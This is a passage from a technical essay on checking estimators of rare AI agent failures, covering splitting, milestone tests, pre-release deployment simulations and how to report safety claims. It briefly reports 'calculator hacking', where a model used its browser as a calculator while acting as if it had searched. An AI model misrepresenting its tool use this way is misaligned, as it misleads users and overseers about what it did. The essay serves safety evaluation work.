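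**Quality of the score.** An evaluator who builds the environment knows which steps lead to failure and can reward exactly those. Wang and colleagues note that language model failures have no natural progress score, and that designing one takes detailed knowledge of how the failures arise. Yang and colleagues argue that a search signal can safely be too broad but not too narrow. If the signal rewards every delete command, including those the agent has no permission to run, some samples are wasted on near misses, which the yes-or-no check then discards. If it rewards only direct commands, deletion by script is undersampled, and no later step in their method can recover the missed failures.

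**Restarted states.** Restoring a container from a snapshot reproduces its state almost exactly. But when an agent is restored inside a company's live systems, its login may have expired or someone else may have changed the files.

**Model version.** Developers update agents often, so the version that the evaluator tested may not be the one in use a month later.

### A series that changes one thing at a time

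An evaluator can approach the real agent in steps, starting from a case on which the estimator passed. They build a series of cases that move gradually toward the real agent on only one of the six differences. Each case needs a reference value and about 50 repeats of the complete estimator. The evaluator then plots the quantile log error and the share of intervals that lie entirely below the reference for each case, and looks for the point where either gets sharply worse.

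| Difference | Steps in the series | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Rarity | Failure rates of about 3 in 100, 3 in 1,000 and 3 in 10,000 | Task, tools and score |
| Length | 10, 30, 100 and 300 actions | Total failure probability |
| Routes to failure | 1, 2, 4 and 8 planted ways to delete the database | Total failure probability |
| Quality of the score | The full score, then the score with one item after another removed | Task and reference value |
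| Restarted states | Exact snapshots, snapshots restored a day later, tool responses written by a model | Task and starting states |
| Model version | Two or three consecutive releases | Task and estimator settings |

Longer runs give an agent more chances to fail, so changing the length of the runs usually changes how rare failures are. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, most tokens became more likely to appear as the outputs grew from 10 to 50 tokens. To vary length alone, the evaluator could plant a failure that depends only on the last ten actions and put routine work before them. Planted failures also keep the compute needed for the reference low.

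Fifty repeats cost $1,500 on the container task. A task with 300 actions might cost 30 times as much per run, so the evaluator will probably have to end the length series at tasks much shorter than the real agent's.

An estimator that works under each of two changes separately may still fail when they occur together. For example, it may work on a short task with eight routes and on a 300-action task with one route, yet fail on a 300-action task with eight routes. The evaluator should therefore add a final case that sets every difference at once to the furthest value at which the estimator passed.

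### Making the same failure rarer

Rarity is the one difference that an evaluator can never fully test, because a reference at the target rate is unaffordable. The best available approach is to take one failure and make it gradually rarer with a setting the evaluator controls, such as how strongly the instructions warn against touching the database. Blending the agent's next-token scores with those of a less safe version changes the rate more smoothly. A reference with a 10% error costs about $320 at a failure rate of 3 in 100, $3,300 at 3 in 1,000, $33,000 at 3 in 10,000 and $330,000 at 3 in 100,000.

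The next table gives an invented example in which the maintenance agent deletes the database either with a direct command or with a faulty clean-up script. Each step of the warning makes the direct command ten times rarer but only halves the rate of the script. The estimator finds only the direct command, and its interval runs from the estimate divided by 1.5 to the estimate multiplied by 1.5.

| Warning strength | Direct command | Faulty script | True failure probability | Share the estimator finds | Coverage of its 95% interval |
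|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.9 × 10⁻² | 1.0 × 10⁻³ | 3.0 × 10⁻² | 97% | 95% |
| 1 | 2.9 × 10⁻³ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.4 × 10⁻³ | 85% | 88% |
| 2 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 54% | 15% |
| 3 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 19% | Near 0 |
| 4 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 4% | Near 0 |

An evaluator who stopped after the first two rows would conclude that the estimator works, since 50 repeats can't reliably distinguish 88% coverage from 95%. The problem shows up in the third row, whose reference costs about $18,500.

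Extrapolating the failure rate goes wrong in the same way. The rate falls by a factor of 8.8 between the first two rows. An evaluator who assumes it keeps falling at that pace will predict 5 × 10⁻⁶ for the last row, which is 13 times too low. The third reference helps here too, because the rate falls by a factor of only 6.3 from the second row to the third, and a flattening trend is a sign that a second route is taking over.

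Extending such a trend to the real agent rests on two assumptions. The first is that no route to failure unseen in the measured range becomes dominant beyond it, and the evidence for this weakens the further the evaluator extrapolates. The second is that the setting makes failures rarer in the same way as whatever makes them rare in the real agent. A stern warning and months of safety training may both bring the rate down to 1 in 10,000 but suppress different routes, so an estimator that works on the failures left after a warning may not work on those left after training.

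### Forecasts checked against larger samples

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict from a few hundred queries how badly a model would behave on tens of thousands, then checked the forecast against the larger data, which they had held back. They used each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a response to it shows the behaviour being forecast.

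1. Take between 100 and 1,000 queries and find the elicitation probability p of each. In most experiments the behaviour is one specific harmful sentence, so p comes directly from the model's token probabilities.
2. Convert each p to a score, −ln(−ln p), and keep the ten highest.
3. Fit a straight line between these scores and the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to the share that matters in a larger deployment, such as the top 1 in 100,000.

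A straight line in these units means that ln p shrinks in magnitude by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose that among 1,000 queries the tenth highest elicitation probability is 10⁻⁶ and the highest is 10⁻⁴. That tenfold step shrinks ln p by a third, so the forecast is about 1 in 460 for the worst of 10,000 queries and 1 in 60 for the worst of 100,000. A model that looks safe in the small test could produce the harmful sentence fairly often for someone who finds the right query.

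To check the forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. They split these into many separate pairs of small evaluation sets and larger deployment sets of 10,000 to 90,000 queries, and tested two Claude models and their base versions. The table gives the average error, in orders of magnitude, for the forecasts and for a simpler method that fits a lognormal distribution to all the queries in the evaluation set.

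| Quantity forecast | Jones and colleagues' method | Lognormal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability in the deployment set | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a chosen elicitation probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful response, up to 500,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50, but 72% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten, so a minority of very poor forecasts must account for much of the average. The method underestimated the highest elicitation probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the lognormal fit.

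The errors depended more on the size of the evaluation set than on how far the forecast reached. With 100 evaluation queries, the average error was about 2 for most deployment sizes. With 1,000, it was about 1.3, and it was no larger for deployments of 90,000 queries than for deployments of 10,000. A graded series should produce this kind of evidence, because it shows no breakdown within the tested range.

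That range covers at most three orders of magnitude, from 100 queries to 90,000, and Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real deployments involve far more. They drew the small and large sets from the same distribution, so the experiment did not test what happens when users change their behaviour. A different kind of query that makes up 1 in 10,000 of the total would appear in only about 10% of 1,000-query evaluation sets, and a straight line fitted to any of the other sets would miss it. The outputs were also single responses or multiple-choice answers, not long agent runs.

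Agent evaluators can use the same design. They fit the trend to the cases in a series whose references are easiest to obtain, record a forecast for the next case, and only then obtain its reference.

### Starting an agent from prepared states

Milestone tests rely on the assumption that success rates from prepared states are at least as high as those in deployment. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this the transport assumption, and it must hold regardless of what happened earlier in the run.

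The assumption can fail even if every milestone test is accurate on average. In their hidden-variable example, one variable decides every attempt in a campaign, which is a series of attempts at the task. Testing two milestones in fresh campaigns gives a success rate of r at each, and so an estimate of r² for the probability that the agent completes the task, but the true probability is r.

The limits of 169 and ten attempts described earlier are based on a published test in which two Gemini 1.0 models each failed all ten attempts at each of four milestones in a task called "Implement paper".

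1. Suppose the success probability is the same at every milestone. Forty failures in a row have a 2.5% chance if that probability is 0.088, so with 97.5% confidence it is no higher.
2. If any failure sends the agent back to the start, it needs four successes in a row, which have probability 0.088⁴, or 6.0 × 10⁻⁵. In 169 attempts there are 166 places where such a streak could begin, so the chance of completing the task is at most 166 × 6.0 × 10⁻⁵, just under 1%.
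3. If the agent keeps its progress, any four successes are enough. Their probability is 0.8% in ten attempts and 1.2% in eleven, so the 1% limit holds for only ten.

Both numbers stay the same if the four probabilities differ, and a computer-assisted proof raises 169 to 185. Each attempt is a try at one milestone, not at the whole task.

At a success rate of 0.088 per milestone, an agent that keeps its progress would complete the task within 169 attempts more than 99.9% of the time. An evaluator who assumed the wrong reset rule could therefore certify a risk below 1% for an agent that is almost sure to succeed. The hidden variable could cause an equally serious error. If it were favourable in 8.8% of campaigns, forty tests in fresh campaigns would still all fail 2.5% of the time, but the agent would complete the task in 8.8% of campaigns under either rule. The evaluator can't use the forty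 failures to tell which of these possibilities holds.

The evaluator can test the transport assumption on an easier version of the task by comparing the agent's success rate at the second milestone from prepared states with its rate from states it reached itself. With 200 attempts from each kind of state, rates of 40% and 55% would differ by about three standard errors. A higher rate from the agent's own states would fit the finding by Højmark and colleagues that milestone estimates often understate true solve rates.

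Splitting needs a similar check on its checkpoints. Suppose 500 uninterrupted runs reach level 1 and 30% of them go on to level 2. If the evaluator restores the 500 level-1 checkpoints and continues each with fresh randomness, about 30% should again reach level 2. A gap of more than about 6 percentage points suggests that restoring a checkpoint changes what happens next.

### Rates before and after release

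The most direct evidence comes from comparing a rate estimated before release with the rate observed afterwards, because this tests several differences at once. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for OpenAI's deployment simulations in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They had each new model regenerate the last response in conversations with its predecessor, graded the responses for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and later applied the same graders to real conversations with the new model. The main test was GPT-5.4. They revised the forecasts for GPT-5.4 after its release but before looking at the outcomes, and corrected two mistakes in the comparison figures after seeing them.

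Across three releases, most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the observed rates. The table gives five examples for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 responses.

| Kind of misbehaviour | Rate for the previous model | Forecast | Observed after release | Error factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 24.9 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 |
| Hate | 17.8 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7 |
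| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 |
| Extremism | 0.8 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5 |

Overall, the simulation did about as well as assuming that the new model would misbehave at the same rate as the old one. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehavior, and its average score was no better. It was more useful for the 11 kinds whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, where it was closer for 8.

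The largest miss was "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 and the observed rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

Williams and colleagues traced their errors by having GPT-5.4 also regenerate responses in its own conversations. Any difference from its real rates then has to come from the restart, because the model and users haven't changed. These differences caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect restart, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect that their software for generating responses differed from the software in the real product, and they have since fixed this. An evaluator could use the same test on any agent already in service, since restarting it from its own stored states should reproduce the failure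 rates in its logs.

Restarting is harder for agents that use tools. In a separate experiment on about 120,000 runs of OpenAI's coding agent by OpenAI employees, a second model imitated the tools. Another model tried to tell the real continuation of a run from the simulated one. At first, it picked the simulated one as real 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, once the imitating model had the original run, the matching code, records of past tool responses and read-only network access. GPT-5.4 misbehaved at similar rates in these simulations and in real runs.

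These comparisons have two limits. The graders were the same before and after release, so their mistakes largely cancel and the comparisons can miss them. The observed rates were also mostly between 1 and 100 per 100,000, which is high enough to measure by counting failures. Nobody can yet make the same comparison for a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations.

An estimate can also go out of date quickly. In 13 of 27 comparisons between consecutive released GPT-5 models, the observed rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in one it changed by a factor of 18. For a typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more within one model's deployment than between consecutive models, although changes to the system prompt may explain some of this.

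An agent's general quality is a poor guide to whether a rare failure has become rarer. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) describes an update to a deployed agent that improved an index of its structured behaviour by 0.2 standard deviations, while the agent's rate of critical failures rose by 4.7 percentage points.

An evaluator using importance sampling must build a new altered agent for each new version, because the previous altered agent may not make the new version's failures more frequent. The evaluator should also repeat at least the cheapest validation case. For the container task, a new reference count and 50 repeats cost just under $5,000.

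## How much validation an assurance claim about failure rates needs

Fifty repeats of an estimator on the container task cost $1,500. A set of 59 such tasks, each with its own reference count, would cost about $200,000. Which is worth paying for depends on whether people will use the estimate to rank risks, to support a decision that other safeguards also protect, or as the main evidence in a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use).

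### Matching the validation to the decision

A team with estimates for ten kinds of failure and time to fix three needs to rank them roughly correctly. An error that affects every estimate equally doesn't change the ranking. Suppose the quantile log error is 0.8, as on the hidden-route chain, and the errors for different failures are independent and roughly normal in orders of magnitude. Two failures whose probabilities differ tenfold will be ranked in the wrong order about 4% of the time, and two that differ threefold about 20% of the time. Around ten validation cases would show whether the errors are this size.

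Uneven errors distort a ranking more. If the estimator finds the only way to leak a file but one of eight ways to delete a database, it will rank the leak too high. The cases should therefore cover the kinds of failure the team wants to rank, and the ranking should show intervals. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue for intervals when evaluating Waymo's self-driving cars in *Confidence Intervals for Rate Estimation with Importance Sampling in Autonomous Vehicle Evaluation*, because point estimates for a mature system are often near zero and can mislead decision-makers when the variance is large.

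An upper bound that supports a decision needs more validation. Suppose a company will let the maintenance agent run unattended if its chance of deleting the database is below 1 in 100,000 per run, and it keeps hourly backups that the agent can't reach. If the bound is ten times too low, the company will have to restore some backups. Before relying on the bound, the evaluator should measure how often it falls below the reference on several cases, including at least one with a hidden route, and compare the bound with a second estimator's result on the real agent.

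If the agent can do something irreversible, such as publishing private files, and the company has no other safeguard, the safety case depends mainly on the bound, and nothing else will catch an error in it. People who did not build the estimator should choose the validation cases and withhold the reference values from its developers. The claim also has to include the chance that the method is wrong.

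Engineers who rely on computer simulations grade their evidence in a similar way. NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) is the latest edition of its requirements. NASA explains in a handbook to the previous edition that the standard covers a simulation of any size if its influence on a decision and the consequences of that decision warrant it. According to Validas' *What Is NASA-STD-7009B?*, a vendor's guide to the 2024 edition, the standard is mandatory for simulations in the red risk category and optional for those in the yellow category. NASA (2026) has also added guidance on artificial intelligence models to the handbook.

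By this logic, a ranking has little influence on any single outcome, and a bound backed by separate safeguards has more. A bound that is the only support for a safety case has the most, so it needs the deepest validation, even if the number is the same in all three uses. But a grade can't replace an error estimate. ESRD, a company that sells simulation software, objects that the standard's scores from 0 to 4 rate how mature a process is but don't quantify the error in a prediction.

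### Carrying doubt about the method into the claim

Suppose splitting gives an upper bound of 10⁻⁷ for the maintenance agent, and the evaluator thinks there is a 1% chance that it missed a route to failure. If it did, the bound is worthless, and the remaining evidence is 3,000 ordinary runs without a failure, which by the rule of three allow a failure probability of up to about 10⁻³. The expected failure probability is then

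0.99 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.01 × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁵.

The answer, 10⁻⁵, is 100 times the bound, and nearly all of it comes from the 1% doubt. More particles wouldn't help, because the answer would still be 10⁻⁵ even if splitting had given a bound of 10⁻⁹.

Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, give the general form for an expert who will say only one thing, that p is at most y with probability 1 − x. The most pessimistic belief consistent with that statement puts probability 1 − x on a failure rate of exactly y and probability x on a system that always fails. The expected failure probability is

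(1 − x) × y + x × 1 = x + y − xy.

In the example without the 3,000 runs, this is 0.01. The formula treats x and y alike, and the claimed failure probability can never be smaller than the expert's doubt. To claim 10⁻³ on this basis, the expert needs 99.91% confidence that the failure probability is below 10⁻⁴. A claim of 10⁻⁶ would require doubt of less than one in a million, and it is hard to see what could justify that much confidence in a progress score.

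Bishop and colleagues then add evidence from n clean runs. The calculation has three steps.

1. Put probability 1 − x on the failure rate y, and probability x on some higher rate z.
2. Multiply each by its chance of producing n clean runs, which is (1 − y)ⁿ or (1 − z)ⁿ, and rescale so that the two add up to 1.
3. Take the average failure rate, and choose the z that makes it largest.

A very high z would almost certainly have produced a failure already, and a very low one adds little to the average. The worst case is close to z = y + 1/n. When x is small, the result is approximately

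y + 0.37x/n.

With 3,000 clean runs, the expected failure probability is 1.3 × 10⁻⁶. The earlier figure of 10⁻⁵ is more cautious because it is based on a probability of 10⁻³ for the missed route, and at that rate 3,000 runs would all be clean only 5% of the time. The earlier figure is a reasonable quick check, but it doesn't use all the evidence from the clean runs.

The table gives the worst-case average for a bound of 10⁻⁷.

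| Doubt about the bound | No ordinary runs | 3,000 clean runs | 100,000 clean runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.9 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 1% | 0.01 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ |

At ten cents a run, 100,000 ordinary runs cost $10,000. For an evaluator with 1% doubt, those runs bring the expected failure probability to within 40% of the bound. Runs of long tasks could cost 30 times as much, but ordinary runs will often still be the cheapest way to limit the harm from a missed route. The runs count as evidence only if the tasks match those in deployment and the judge would have caught a failure. Bishop and colleagues make both assumptions in their calculation.

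The doubt x must also include statistical error. A 95% upper bound falls below the true value up to 5% of the time, so it can't support 99% confidence. Reducing this part of the doubt loosens the bound only a little. In idealised adaptive splitting with 1,000 particles and an estimate of 10⁻⁷, the 95% upper bound is about 1.2 times the estimate and the 99.9% bound is about 1.5 times. With the 99.9% bound, the rest of x is almost entirely doubt about the method.

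No number of clean runs can bring the result below y. But Bishop and colleagues show that it can keep falling if the expert gives some probability to the system having no faults at all. That probability is hard to justify for an agent with the permissions needed to cause the failure, because a language model that samples from its full distribution gives every token some chance. If the agent has no permission to delete the database, a failure probability of exactly zero becomes a reasonable possibility.

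A single expected value also doesn't show how the risk is spread. An expected failure probability of 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ means 1.3 failures on average over a million runs. Treating that value as the agent's true failure probability gives a 74% chance of at least one failure. Under the same beliefs, the real chance is at most about 10%, because most of the expected failures come from the unlikely case in which a missed route causes hundreds of them. Bishop and colleagues warn that the most pessimistic belief for one measure is generally not the most pessimistic for another, so the evaluator should redo the calculation for the quantity the decision depends on.

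When the evidence leaves too much doubt about a claim, people can sometimes change the decision so that a weaker claim is enough. Bishop and colleagues describe an example from Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station licensed in the 1990s. Its computer-based protection system, which has to shut down the reactor in an emergency, was originally required to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands. Experts couldn't agree that the evidence supported that figure. A review of the whole plant found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because the station had a second, simpler protection system for which engineers could make a stronger claim. Later tests supported the 1 in 1,000 figure at high confidence.

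For the maintenance agent, the second system might be the backups. They help only if the same event can't defeat both safeguards, so a backup the agent can also delete should not count.

### The number of validation cases

Validation cases can help estimate x, which concerns how often the estimator works on a case that nobody has tried. The evaluator needs many different cases, each contributing one interval that either contains the reference value or misses it. Running the estimator 50 times on one case measures its coverage only on that case.

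If the intervals cover the reference in all 59 of 59 cases, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the method covers at least 95% of similar cases, because a method with exactly 95% coverage would pass this test with probability 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. A correct 95% interval would therefore fail about 19 times out of 20, and a method with 99% coverage would pass only about 55% of the time. Methods with coverage above 95% are more likely to pass if the evaluator uses more cases and allows a few misses. Each row of the next table supports the same 95% claim.

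| Validation cases | Misses allowed | Chance that a method with 99% coverage passes |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 55% |
| 93 | 1 | 76% |
| 124 | 2 | 87% |
| 181 | 4 | 96% |

An evaluator testing ordinary 95% intervals should aim to support a weaker claim than 95% coverage. If the test allows up to 12 misses in 200 cases, passing it supports a claim of at least 90% coverage, and a method with exactly 95% coverage passes about 80% of the time. For an upper bound, only intervals entirely below the reference value should count as misses.

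Supporting a doubt of 1% in this way takes 299 cases without a miss. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, give a less demanding calculation for a development method that has always worked so far. Starting from no opinion about its success rate, an observer who has seen n successes in n attempts should expect the next attempt to succeed with probability

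(n + 1)/(n + 2).

The doubt after n successes is then 1/(n + 2), which falls to 1% after 98 successes. This is fewer than the 299 cases needed for a 95% limit because the doubt is an average over possible success rates. Ten successes, which may be closer to what most evaluators can manage, leave a doubt of about 8%. With that doubt, a splitting bound of 10⁻⁷ and 3,000 clean runs, the expected failure probability is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, roughly 100 times the bound.

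Planted failures make it practical to use more cases, because one set of ordinary runs can supply the reference for many of them. But they also make it less plausible that the cases and the real agent are drawn from the same population, which every number in this part of the calculation assumes.

Littlewood and Strigini distinguish two errors. One comes from seeing only a sample of the population, and it shrinks as the sample grows. The other comes from uncertainty about whether the new product belongs to that population, and a larger sample does not reduce it. They ask, for example, whether building a system that lands an aircraft automatically is similar to building one that controls it throughout the flight, and point out that nobody has a measure of similarity that would answer the question.

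For rare agent failures, the real agent clearly lies outside the tested population in at least one respect. Evaluators can compute brute-force references at failure rates of 10⁻³ or 10⁻⁴, but the claim may concern a rate of 10⁻⁷. The 59 cases may also be less varied than their number suggests. Suppose they consist of about ten variants of each of six environments, and the estimator either succeeds on every variant of an environment or fails on every one. Then there are six independent results, and six successes support only the statement that the method covers at least 61% of similar environments.

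Selection is also a problem, because an estimator's developers tend to keep the cases they have learned to pass. The evaluator can reduce it by first writing down the population of cases, for example as a list of task types, numbers of routes and lengths, and then drawing from it at random. Someone who has not seen the progress score should plant the failures. Cases the developers used to adjust the estimator should no longer count. Even then, the evaluator should treat the uncertainty calculated from the cases as a minimum and add a judgement about how much the real agent differs from them.

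### The limits of testing

Software engineers faced the same problem decades ago, when aviation authorities required critical systems in civil aircraft to have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. It was unclear how anyone could show this before the aircraft flew.

Littlewood and Strigini worked out what failure-free testing can show. If a system has run for t₀ hours without failing, and the observer has no other information, the chance that it survives another t hours is

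t₀/(t₀ + t).

If the only evidence about a system is that it has run for some time without failure, it has an even chance of running that long again without failure. Supporting a claim that its median time to failure is a billion hours therefore takes a billion hours of failure-free operation, or good prior reason to believe it is that reliable. The same reasoning applies approximately to agent runs. After 3,000 clean runs and with no other evidence, the chance of a million more without a failure is about 0.3%.

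They also considered evidence other than testing, such as a development method's good track record, mathematical proofs and models of how components combine. Each has limits, and they concluded that combining these kinds of evidence would support only a slightly stronger claim.

Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* calculates that if a system has a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ on a ten-hour flight, testing a single copy would take more than a million years on average to produce the first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

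Agents are easier to copy than flight computers. If a run takes two minutes, 10,000 containers could complete a billion runs in about 139 days. At ten cents a run, that would cost $100 million and produce one failure on average at p = 10⁻⁹. Looking back after 20 years, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) noted in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that cheap computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. Confidence then depends on whether the simulated environment and the program that judges the results are completely trustworthy. If the program judging an agent misses one kind of deletion, it will miss it in every run.

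The most relevant part of Butler and Finelli's argument for splitting is about calculations that produce tiny failure estimates from modest tests. In the 1980s, engineers hoped to build very reliable systems by having separate teams write three versions of a program and taking a majority vote of their outputs. If each version fails on one input in a million, independently of the others, at least two fail on about 3 inputs in a trillion. At one input per second, the chance of a system failure in an hour is about 10⁻⁸. Without the assumption of independence, the chance could be anywhere from zero to about 10⁻².

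Testing can't settle whether versions of a program fail independently when joint failures are very rare. Suppose two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours. If they were independent, they would fail together roughly once in ten billion hours. If the true rate of joint failures were one in ten million hours, a test lasting 100 years would most likely see none, and engineers might well conclude that the versions were independent. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson with 27 versions of a program and a million inputs, joint failures were frequent enough to reject independence. Butler and Finelli conclude that experiments at moderate failure rates can show that an independence model is wrong, but can never show that it is right at very low failure rates.

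### Where splitting gets its strength

The milestone method is open to the same objection, because it multiplies success rates measured from prepared states as if the milestones were independent. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues report that Phuong and colleagues used the forty failed milestone attempts on the "Implement paper" task to derive an upper bound below 1 in 2,700 on the chance of completing the task in one attempt. Forty failed attempts at the whole task would support an upper bound of only about 9% at the same nominal confidence of 97.5%. The first bound is Bayesian and the second is not, but nearly all of the 240-fold gap comes from multiplying the milestones.

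Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues also show how much a stated assumption can reduce the testing needed. They calculate how many clean results an evaluator needs to show that an agent has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of completing a four-milestone task in a million attempts. The evaluator needs about 1,200 if every failure sends the agent back to the start, but about 16 million if the agent keeps its progress.

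Splitting partly addresses Butler and Finelli's objection. It multiplies fractions without assuming independence, because the copies start from states that the agent itself reached.

But a tight upper bound still assumes that no hidden route to failure is both too rare for the starting runs to find and more likely than the bound allows. A thousand starting runs without a direct failure rule out, at 95% confidence, only routes with a probability above about 3 × 10⁻³. If the reported bound is 10⁻⁷, the assumption accounts for the remaining factor of 30,000. Another 100,000 ordinary runs without a failure would reduce that factor to about 300. This factor, the limit from ordinary runs alone divided by the claimed bound, is easy to calculate and shows how much of a claim depends on the method. Tests on cases with higher failure rates can expose a faulty assumption, as in Butler and Finelli's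 argument, but they can't confirm it at 10⁻⁷.

None of this sets a universal limit on how low a failure rate we can claim. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that other writers had credited them with fixed limits of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵. They argued that the limit depends on the system and the evidence about it, and changes as experience accumulates. We might well be able to justify claiming a lower failure rate for an agent that can take only a few kinds of action than for one with full access to a company's cloud accounts.

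When Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993, British nuclear guidance did not let anyone assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, whatever the evidence. The guidelines for civil aircraft gave no number for software errors, on the grounds that the available methods could not support one, and described good development practice instead. Littlewood and Strigini thought that following such practice gave far less assurance than was needed. For agents, the nuclear approach seems the better model, because designers can use the limit to work out how much protection they must put around the software.

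### What a report should disclose

Readers can judge a claim only if they can see how much of it rests on counting and how much on assumptions. An earlier edition of the NASA standard, as quoted by NASA, has this rule: "if nothing was done a clear statement to that effect is to be documented." A report of a rare-failure estimate should likewise disclose the following and state which checks were not made.

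- **The failure probability being estimated.** The definition of the failure, the distribution of tasks, the limit on actions, and whether the number is per run, per message or per campaign.
- **The judge.** How often it misses real failures and flags safe runs, and how the evaluator measured this. Chen and colleagues assume that their automatic filter passes every true event on to human reviewers, and note that the assumption can be relaxed by giving unflagged cases some chance of review too.
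- **The agent and its environment.** The model version, the full text the agent received, its permissions, the dates of the runs, and any tool responses that another model simulated.
- **The estimator.** The progress score or altered agent, the number of particles or samples, and every complete attempt, including those that returned zero. The report should also count the runs spent on tuning.
- **The interval.** Its formula, and its measured coverage with misses below the reference counted separately. Bounds for related events should also be consistent. Chen and colleagues point out that some standard methods can give a broad class of events a lower bound than one of its parts. A report that gave "deletes any database" a smaller upper bound than "deletes the production database" would confuse its readers.
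- **The validation cases.** How many there were, who chose them, which ones the developers saw in advance, and the results on every case, including any that were later dropped.
- **Ordinary runs of the real agent.** How many there were, how many failed, the upper limit they support without any other method, and the ratio between that limit and the claimed bound.
- **Other estimates.** The results from any second estimator, and the types of failure that each one found.
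- **The remaining doubt.** The probability that the estimator missed something important, who judged it and on what evidence, and the expected failure probability once that doubt is included.
- **The use of the claim.** The decision it supports, what other safeguards would catch an error, and which changes to the model, tools or tasks would make the estimate out of date.
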